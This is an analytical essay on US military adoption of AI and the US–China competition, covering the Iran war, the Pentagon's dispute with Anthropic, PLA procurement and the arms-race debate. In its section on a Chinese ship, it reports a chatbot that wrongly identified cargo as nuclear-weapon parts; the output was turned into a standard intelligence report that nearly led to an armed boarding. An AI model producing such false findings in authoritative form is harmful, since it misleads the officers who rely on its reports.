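In office work the danger is mostly waste, the fourth kind of overreach, because a badly drafted letter does little harm. One early exchange gives a small reason to doubt Schneider's fear that software will give leaders the answers they want. *Pete Hegseth's Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes*, in The New Republic, describes a Reddit screenshot that appears to show the chatbot calling a hypothetical second strike on the survivors of a boat attack "unambiguously illegal". Hegseth was defending a real strike of that kind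 at the time. Nobody has shown that the answer reached a commander, and a single unverified screenshot proves little about how the system usually responds.

The rest of the department followed the memorandum. On 20 April 2026 the Air Force released data and AI strategies aligned with the department's, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. The Pentagon also widened its choice of suppliers. It had awarded Google a $200 million contract in July 2025, and in February 2026 it reached a deal with OpenAI and reportedly another for Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. In May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to offer it their AI technology, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

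These agreements benefit the United States because commercial firms pay most of the cost of developing the models and the Pentagon can make them compete with one another. But rivals can sign similar contracts, so Scharre's point about using the same technology better also applies here.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran at the end of February 2026. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that, according to two sources, the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the strikes, though it was unclear exactly how. Telegraph India's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a ‘supply-chain risk’* describes intelligence analysis and help with planning as the likely uses. According to Scharre's more specific account, AI ranked targets. Hegseth claimed that American forces were using "every tool of AI", according to The New Republic's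 *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

The strikes killed several of Iran's senior leaders and damaged or destroyed many strategic sites. But according to American intelligence assessments obtained by the New York Times and summarised in The Indian Express' *Trump claimed Iran was ‘decimated’*, Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile missile launchers and nearly the same share of its missiles about a month into a ceasefire. It had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's daily oil consumption passes. The campaign had also used up much of the American stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot interceptors. The White House rejects the assessments and insists that it crushed Iran's military.

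Crediting AI with the damage or blaming it for the missiles that survived is not justified. Iran may have kept its launchers because software failed to find them, crews hid them well, American commanders preferred other targets, or Iran dug out sites that the strikes had buried. The same forces without AI might have done worse. Software also cannot help much with a shortage of missiles. If it lets planners find targets faster than factories can replace the missiles fired, it may even make the shortage come sooner.

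Overconfidence, the second kind of overreach, explains the war much better than faulty software does. President Trump had promised that it would last no more than six weeks. After six months it had no clear end, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards controlled commercial shipping through the strait, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in NDTV's *Tulsi Gabbard 'Predicted' Iran War Course Even Before Trump Greenlit It*. Days before Trump approved the attack, his intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had told him that killing Iran's supreme leader would probably bring a harder-line government to power and that Iran would rush to close the strait. Military leaders had also warned him about casualties and the weapons stockpile.

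So the president had good advice and overrode it. The Journal's account attributes his decision to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who presented the war as a rare chance to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme, and to Trump's wish for a legacy. Software plays no part in this explanation. An AI-first Pentagon may have made him more confident, but that is a guess, and governments expected quick victories long before AI existed. Citing the war as proof that military AI leads to overreach would require evidence about what Trump believed AI would do for him.

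The clearest benefit for the United States may be experience that exercises cannot give, because Iran had every reason to hide its launchers and put out decoys. If the Pentagon kept good records of where its software went wrong, it now has data that China would find hard to copy. Hegseth had already counted two decades of combat data among America's advantages before the war.

### The strike on a primary school

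A strike on a primary school during the war has also become part of the argument over AI targeting. The accounts of Claude's use in Iran do not connect the model to that strike or to any other particular target, so AI's role is unknown from those accounts. American forces used AI somewhere in the campaign, but that does not show that it chose the school. Claims in Chinese state media can't settle the question, because Beijing gains when American AI looks reckless.

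An investigation would have to find out whether software proposed the building as a target, what data it relied on, how old the data were, and how long anyone spent checking them. If a model misread recent images and a hurried officer approved the result, the strike would be a grave example of fielding an unreliable system. If an analyst had entered the school years earlier as part of a military compound, the original error would be a familiar human one, although fast software might still have contributed by leaving people less time to notice it. The use of AI would therefore not be enough to show that it was at fault.

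### The Chinese ship

A better-documented error involved a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. It became public only in September. Every account is based on a single CNN report of 18 September by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The fullest retelling is Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

The episode began with intelligence about the ship's cargo list from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officers who received the report treated it like any other. The military prepared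 to intercept the ship, with armed personnel ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and called off the interception. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors.

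CNN relied on four unnamed people, two of whom described the armed boarding party. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP for *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story is credible, but it rests on one newsroom's sources because the many articles that followed add no independent confirmation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A government system seems more likely because the chatbot had access to secret signals intelligence.

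One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. In 1993, long before chatbots, American officials accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none, Beijing demanded an apology, and the crisis ended there. China is far stronger now, and the 2026 boarding would have taken place in the middle of a war, so a similar mistake might have had worse consequences.

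The *Yinhe* incident also shows that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. The difference with AI was that it hid where the claim had come from. An officer reading a chatbot's answer may remember that chatbots make things up. When the same answer has the headings and phrasing of an intelligence report, the reader has no such reminder and may be subject to automation bias without knowing that a machine was involved.

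AI can also produce more false alarms even if it makes reports more accurate on average. Suppose analysts write 100 reports a month and 2 percent are seriously wrong, which gives two false alarms. If a chatbot helps them write 1,000 reports and only 1 percent are seriously wrong, that gives ten. Unless the staff who check reports also become ten times faster, more errors will get through.

This episode comes closest to showing the first kind of overreach, and it also risked the third, provoking a rival. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no common standard for checking their output. A department that had written such a standard before handing out chatbots might have caught the error at the analyst's desk. Still, people did catch it before anyone boarded the ship. CNN's account also can't show how many AI-assisted reports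 were right, or whether some found dangerous cargo that an unaided analyst would have missed, since such successes usually stay secret.

### The dispute with Anthropic

While American forces were using Claude against Iran, the US government was trying to get rid of it. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the only company whose AI model ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum conflicted with these terms. It ordered the department to use models free of company restrictions on lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" wording into its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

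The Pentagon argued that it did not need the limits because the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and its own policies restrict autonomous weapons. Emil Michael also said in MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* that the department should not have to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to shoot down enemy drones. Amodei replied that today's models are too unreliable for weapons that choose targets without people, and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do.

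The two sides were closer on the uses than on who should control them. The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic said that the accompanying legal language would let the military ignore them. Anthropic's worry has some basis, since a department can rewrite its own policies, and the January memorandum required the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The Pentagon's worry also has some basis, since a commander who depends on a private company's terms of service may find in a crisis that he has misread them.

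On 27 February, about an hour before a Pentagon deadline for Anthropic to back down, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars it from defence work, and within hours OpenAI announced that it would supply its models for classified networks (WKNO, *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic*, 2026). The strikes on Iran began that weekend. The government had previously taken similar measures against foreign companies such as Huawei, but Anthropic was apparently the first American company to face them.

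The removal showed how much the department relied on one supplier. On 6 March its chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including key systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. She would grant exemptions only for critical work that had no workable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, citing Axios, reports that defence officials expected the removal to be complicated and that Grok might not be an equal substitute. Palantir, which had built Claude into some of its defence products, might also have to switch.

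The Air Force Research Laboratory also told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, ahead of the department's deadline, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). The department's 180-day period ended on 2 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that nine days later, officials were still preparing to move all classified work off Claude by October. They had also begun to deploy other companies' models tuned for military use.

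Meanwhile, the courts divided over the government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that the government could not punish Anthropic by ordering every agency to cut ties and forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon has since announced that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

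Of the four kinds of overreach, this is closest to spending more than the gain is worth, since the department had to build Claude into its classified systems and then remove it. Haste is only part of the explanation, because a slower Pentagon with the same demands would have had the same quarrel. But it might have waited until two companies' models were running on its classified networks, so that losing one would have mattered less. Hegseth's own memorandum calls for systems whose parts the department can replace as quickly as commercial firms replace theirs, but replacing Claude took about seven months.

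Seven months in the middle of a war is still quick for the Pentagon, and less than a third of the time CJADC2 took to deploy worldwide. A competitor was ready within hours, which suggests that the United States depends less on any single AI company than on having several good ones. No enemy cut off the supply. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, its two limits had not affected any mission, and Amodei offered to help with the transition. The government chose to switch to get unrestricted use, which means giving up Anthropic's future models despite Hegseth's order that soldiers should have the newest models within 30 days.

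The switch also made some of the experience gained in Iran less useful. What officers learned about Claude's habits, such as which answers needed a second look, is of little use with its replacements, and they will have to learn the new models' weaknesses from the beginning. Records of Iranian decoys and misread vehicles can still help to test or train any company's model.

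## Is China the cautious rival?

Writers who favour restraint usually present China as the patient rival that should gain if haste weakens the United States. China has not used AI in a war of its own, and its diplomats have urged prudence with military AI since 2021. But an army can be slow to adopt AI for reasons other than caution. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), keep most of their AI programmes secret but publish some purchasing notices. Researchers have used these notices to compare what China asks of other countries with what it is trying to buy for itself.

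### What China asks of other countries

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) sets out China's official view for the members of a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. Beijing calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It also calls on them to keep weapons under human control, make sure that a person can suspend them at any time, and avoid the premature use of technologies that could cause serious harm, and not to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony.

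These lines touch on all three kinds of restraint, from cautious fielding to shared limits. But China makes no specific promise about its own forces that a rival could check. It does not define "absolute" advantage, and a country that trails the United States gives up little by renouncing it. The paper also lets states keep developing advanced weapons, and it objects to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, a complaint that fits American limits on what Chinese firms may buy. TNW's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the text "gibberish" for not saying whether China intends to build them. That is too harsh, because a real requirement that a person can stop a weapon at any time would rule out some designs.

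Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, sees no basic conflict between Chinese and American principles. On the American side, Qi, who teaches at Peking University, cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Chinese examples are all diplomatic papers and initiatives. The PLA may have internal rules like the American directive, but Qi does not mention any. Qi concludes that neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI.

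A researcher writing in the state-run newspaper Global Times contrasts China's "human-centric" approach with American "accelerationist" policy. The domestic rules offered as proof, such as the Data Security Law and the measures on generative AI services, mainly govern companies and civilian data. "Human control" also has a particular meaning in China. *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, a study of the debate among Chinese officials, officers and academics, identifies control led by the Communist Party as one of the concept's defining principles. Another is deliberate ambiguity, which lets China cooperate abroad without restricting itself.

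### What the PLA is preparing for

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization linked them through data networks. Intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. The PLA's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a doctrinal text, calls this a "new military revolution", according to ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

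Chinese military doctrine treats war as a contest between systems. The PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command centres that the enemy's other forces depend on. AI would help find these targets, for example by comparing satellite images, radio signals and ship movements to identify a relay that a fleet cannot operate without. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". His reasoning resembles German thinking after HMS Dreadnought, when a new class of ship seemed to let a latecomer compete from a nearly equal position.

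China's official timetable is mixed. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the armed forces should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to PTI. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that at the same session he pressed them to meet their goals for 2027, the PLA's centenary. The PLA has also rewritten more than 80 percent of its military glossary, adding terms for drones and animal-like robots, partly because of what it learned from watching the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East (72news.ru's *Китай переписал военный словарь для войн с дронами и ИИ*, 2026, citing the South China Morning Post).

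At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets meant to fly beside piloted ones. A parade proves that the machines exist, but not that they work under attack or that units know how to use them. A China Aerospace Studies Institute study, reported by FlightGlobal, warns against assuming that the PLA is integrating new drones as fast as it develops them. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats integration as the key to the PLA's goals.

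### What the purchasing notices show

The most detailed public evidence comes from CSET, a Georgetown research centre. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied the PLA's requests for bids, which describe what it wants before it awards a contract, and gathered more than 9,000 from the same two years. Both teams used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related documents, and checked part of the results by hand.

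| | Requests | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, 2023–24 | More than 9,000 | 2,857 |
| Organisations involved | Not counted | 3,789 bidders, 1,560 winners |
| Published value | Mostly small budgets | $535.5 million across 2,090 contracts |
| Best evidence of | What the PLA wants | Who supplies it |

The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent, though McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 percent. The average contract with a published price was worth about $256,000. Together these contracts are worth less than three of the $200 million deals that the Pentagon has offered single AI companies, and they make up a tiny part of China's defence budget of several hundred billion dollars. The notices leave out classified contracts, so the true total is certainly higher.

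The documents include many things besides weapons. CSET's definition covers hardware that "may incorporate" AI, including virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system, but the requests they did find are often surprisingly specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others wanted software that predicts unrest from news and social media, or a library of video and audio in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver.

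The small budgets and short deadlines suggest that these are experiments, which the PLA probably expects to fail fairly often. Plummer recommended a similar approach to the Pentagon, with constant trials before any reorganisation, and it may be a careful way to learn. But in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) the same three CSET researchers describe the trials as part of a transformation of the whole force, and they think rapid experimentation will help the PLA learn even from systems that fail.

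Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the requests don't show whether anyone built a system, whether it worked or whether soldiers use it. Other researchers will struggle to check the work, because the documents are no longer online and CSET withholds the references to them. CSET's researchers recommend tighter limits on chip sales to China and faster American procurement, so they have a policy to defend. Still, an army that was declining to develop military AI would be unlikely to issue thousands of requests.

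The PLA's intended uses for the technology also matter. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for AI that detects submarines, where the United States leads, and some for software that tracks satellites precisely enough to target them. They do not separate the attack submarines that might fight over Taiwan from the missile submarines that deter a nuclear attack, and an American planner could not safely assume that the PLA would spare the missile submarines. China has also reportedly used generative AI in disinformation campaigns aimed at Taiwan. Beijing's position paper opposes using AI to undermine other countries' territory, but Beijing counts Taiwan as its own, so neither that position nor patient testing would reassure Taiwan.

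### Four reasons the PLA might be slow

Nobody outside China knows how much AI the PLA uses, so the PLA may not be slow to adopt it. If it is, the cause could be deliberate caution, party control over commanders, a lack of data and combat experience, or a shortage of chips.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) is the best evidence for caution. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of them by people affiliated with the PLA. Many of the writers feared that untrustworthy systems would start or widen wars, kill civilians or fire on friendly troops, and some expected such systems to be less effective in battle. Criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, so private doubts may be more common than published ones. But Bresnick can't say whether these writers influence policy, and they wrote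 before the PLA began buying tools built on DeepSeek's models. They also complained that the PLA's testing standards were weak, and an army that tests its systems poorly is not being careful, even if it adopts them slowly.

Party control of the military may also restrain China's use of autonomous weapons. At the July 2026 session Xi said that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", according to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026). Autonomous weapons fit poorly with that rule because they act without human approval for each action. Cheung, in *The PRC’s Robotics Industry*, told a congressional commission that the PLA's centralised command may slow its shift to autonomy. An analyst named Arostegui, quoted by Gertz in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*, expects political oversight and ethical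 reviews to slow PLA units in a fast-moving battle.

Yet distrust of commanders also creates demand for AI. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because its leaders doubt their officers' judgement. A party that wants control would want software that shows headquarters everything and proposes what to do. Some officers want to go further. Sizov (2026) reports in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* that the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, writing in a leading Chinese military journal, recommended using AI to automate decisions in real time. Other scholars in the same journal preferred people and machines to decide together.

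The PLA has less data and experience than its rivals. To train its software, it needs classified images of foreign equipment and recordings of radar signals, and it has few from real fighting. It may be trying to learn from Russia's experience. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) relays a report in The Economist, based on anonymous sources, that PLA soldiers trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. Russian instructors could teach them tactics and warn them of common mistakes, but probably could not teach the habits that come from months of being jammed.

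Chips are the hardest constraint to measure. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed chips between 2023 and 2026, but they say they can't estimate how widely the PLA uses such chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars from export to China, to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. That number would suit a research project rather than wide military use. Some of the shortage is also Beijing's choice, since many PLA procurement notices require Chinese technology and the government makes companies seek approval before buying Nvidia's H200, which Washington agreed to license for sale in December 2025.

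Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate caution | The PLA delays systems that have passed their trials, or binds its own units to published test rules | It fields systems that its own testers doubt |
| Party control | Software for headquarters spreads quickly while weapons that act alone do not | Field commanders get both at the same pace |
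| Lack of data and experience | Adoption speeds up after joint training or a small war | Adoption is just as slow in logistics, where peacetime data are plentiful |
| Limits on chips | Adoption speeds up when more chips arrive | Small programs that need little computing power also spread slowly |

Researchers could begin by counting how many purchasing notices require test results before delivery and checking whether that share is rising. The H200 licences offer another way to investigate, provided Beijing lets companies buy the chips. Knowing whether caution or a lack of chips is slowing the army would help predict what comes next, because getting the chips would speed it up only if the shortage was the cause.

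### How far behind are Chinese models?

The PLA relies heavily on models from Chinese companies. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. If those models trail badly, the software built on them might too.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI vary widely. The shortest comes from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who worked in the technology industry in China for 35 years. Graylin writes that the gap was two to three months in spring 2026, down from 12 to 14 months, but does not say who measured it. Other estimates range from three to seven months, and one puts the gap at 2.7 percent on the Arena leaderboard. The longest is 12 to 18 months, which is how long Anthropic's Jack Clark said the best cyber abilities would take to become openly available. His estimate bears on China because Chinese companies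 make many of the strongest open models.

The estimates differ partly because some measure the gap in months and others in test scores. If an American model scores 90 on a test in January and a Chinese model reaches 90 in June, the Chinese model is five months behind. If the best American score in June is 92, the Chinese model is also only about 2 percent behind. The date of the comparison matters too, since the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release. Graylin notes that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the American leaders "at the time of release".

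Clark's figure is also longer because it concerned one difficult skill in models that American companies had partly withheld, while most comparisons use public models and general tests. Graylin replies that GPT-5.5, which anyone can use, is as good at cyber tasks as the withheld model Mythos. But GPT-5.5 is also American, so its performance shows that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short, not that China had caught up. Both men have a stake in the debate, since Graylin wants narrower export controls and Clark's company has called for the United States to lock in its lead.

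Graylin also cites reports that American planners prepared for the Iran war with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If the reports are right, the American military's delay in adopting new models was longer than any of these estimates of the gap between the countries.

### Competing on use instead of on the frontier

Some analysts think China is focused on putting AI to wide use rather than on winning the contest that worries Washington. On this view, a country gains power from AI when its factories, ports and hospitals use it, and a cheap model that is slightly behind the best will usually do. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Burrows (2026) writes that China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction. He also cites a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said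 they trusted AI, against 32 percent in the United States. Graylin adds that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as comparable American ones.

China leads in factory automation, but its lead in using AI is less certain. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI. Burrows reports that only 40 percent of American and European firms have built AI into their work, but gives no matching figure for China.

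Graylin explains the difference in strategy with a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The United States is chasing the stag, an AI far beyond human ability, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. A hunter who chases the stag alone catches nothing. But the comparison holds only if the United States needs China's help to build such an AI, and Graylin does not show that it does. An American company might build one alone. China's strategy would then look like a bet that such an AI is impossible or that the United States will have to share it.

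That bet is also ambitious. The Chinese government pushes AI through the economy with industrial policy, and Burrows himself describes deployment as a race that the West must win. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the PLA also draws on commercial technology, and CSET's researchers have seen notices in which it requested DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms. Companies outside the traditional arms industry made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two AI contracts. Graylin attributes the open release of models to competition among Chinese firms for customers and talent, so it is not a sign of state restraint either.

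China could still benefit from one kind of American overreach even if it is not restrained itself. If American firms have spent far more on data centres than they will earn back, as Ferguson suspects, China will have avoided much of that waste, whether through good judgement or because it lacked chips. It is less protected against unreliable systems. A PLA that adopts "good enough" commercial models as quickly as it can buy them would face the same hidden errors as the Pentagon, with less experience of war to help it notice them.

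## Is there an AI arms race, and what does calling it one do?

American officials and technology executives often call the competition with China over AI an arms race, but many scholars of international politics think the term does not fit. Some also argue that the race narrative, the public claim that states are in an AI contest that has a finish line and that they must win, does harm whether or not it is true. A state that hurries to win may be making sacrifices for an advantage that does not exist. But if China is racing, an American government that dismissed the idea could fall behind without noticing.

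### Does military AI fit the definition?

The best-known test is Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Wallace defined an arms race as two or more states raising their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable strength, and their foreign policies must depend closely on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In arms races it exceeded 10 percent and could reach 20 to 25.

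Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the strength and interdependence conditions for an arms race but clearly failed the spending condition. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 percent of the total. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent. It may have grown since, because three months later Hegseth issued his order to adopt AI as fast as possible.

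The Pentagon's AI budget request has grown faster than the military budgets in Wallace's arms races. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on a news site that covers AI, puts the request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, a narrower count than Bloomberg's. That is growth of about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. But Wallace measured whole military budgets, and an item that makes up 1 percent of a budget and grows by 31 percent raises the total by only 0.3 percent. Britain had to raise taxes to pay for its battleships, whereas software is cheap enough that two states could compete hard over it for years without either budget looking abnormal. Scharre's figures are good evidence that the United States is not exhausting itself on military AI, which was Kennedy's worry, but weak evidence about how hard the two armed forces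 are competing.

It is harder to check whether each side is responding to the other. Transformer dates American officials' fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Two years later, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The PLA's purchasing notices, however, list what it wants to buy but not why, and some of its demand for AI would exist even if the United States had no military AI, because the Communist Party distrusts its own officers.

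In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian of war Sir Lawrence Freedman describes how states can become locked in competitions that owe as much to domestic pressures as to real need. Wallace would not have counted such a competition as an arms race. By Wallace's definition, critics who blame company lobbying for the rivalry are therefore also arguing that no arms race exists.

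Other scholars set different thresholds or none at all. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, an academic forum, rejects the idea of a single AI arms race but still refers to "AI-assisted arms races" in the plural.

Scharre calls the situation a security dilemma and, more recently, an "adoption competition", in which the armed force whose culture absorbs AI best gains the advantage. His historical model is the Industrial Revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Industrialisation was not an arms race, but it did much to determine which countries could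 conquer others. Despite his reassuring title, Scharre's argument makes falling behind look more dangerous, because he expects the largest gains from AI to come outside the armed forces.

He also thinks one part of the competition could become an arms race in the biological sense, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other and neither pulls ahead. If each army automates more decisions to react faster than the other, both may end up with less human control and no gain in relative speed. Such a race would need little money, so Wallace's test would not detect it.

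### Is the race an American invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the story that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to gain lasting dominance through it. He concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him with approval. It adds that the two countries have not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, as it did with Nvidia's H200. A government would be unlikely to sell such chips to its rival if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world.

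Transformer's evidence comes from Chinese plans and budgets. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest blueprint of Beijing's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls for using AI across industry, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing and shrinking population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths" for general AI but does not choose one. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would require pooling the country's computing power, which the government has not done. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

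A secret programme could be missing from public documents, but the lack of pooled computing power is stronger evidence against one, because data centres of the necessary size are difficult to conceal. The evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the race to superintelligence, but "fiction" is too strong a word for the wider competition. A Chinese government plan set off the American alarm in 2017, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all talked about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more measured in an earlier paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which warned about the risks of race rhetoric but accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced goals.

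His claim also says little about armed forces, because no American had to invent the PLA's plans for intelligentization.

### Who gains from the story?

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the American technology industry has used the race with China to advance its own policies. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the study, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the article and the study are one piece of evidence.

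Technology executives have repeatedly cited competition with China when speaking to US officials and lawmakers. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale received a $249 million Pentagon contract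 in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive makes similar arguments, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

These cases show that people who profit from the narrative repeat it, but not that it won them the contracts. The Pentagon was already looking for software like Palantir's, and the companies might have won the same work by promising to save money. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, thinks the narrative does have an effect: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

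The companies also use the race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the limits misguided and argues that America wins by selling its technology everywhere. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, in support of policies ranging from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules. If rivals in the same industry can use the race to justify whatever suits them, a government's belief in the race is a poor guide to what it will do.

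Transformer concedes that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded RAND and CSET, two of the institutions it says apparently shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI. Its willingness to criticise groups its own funder has supported makes it a little more credible.

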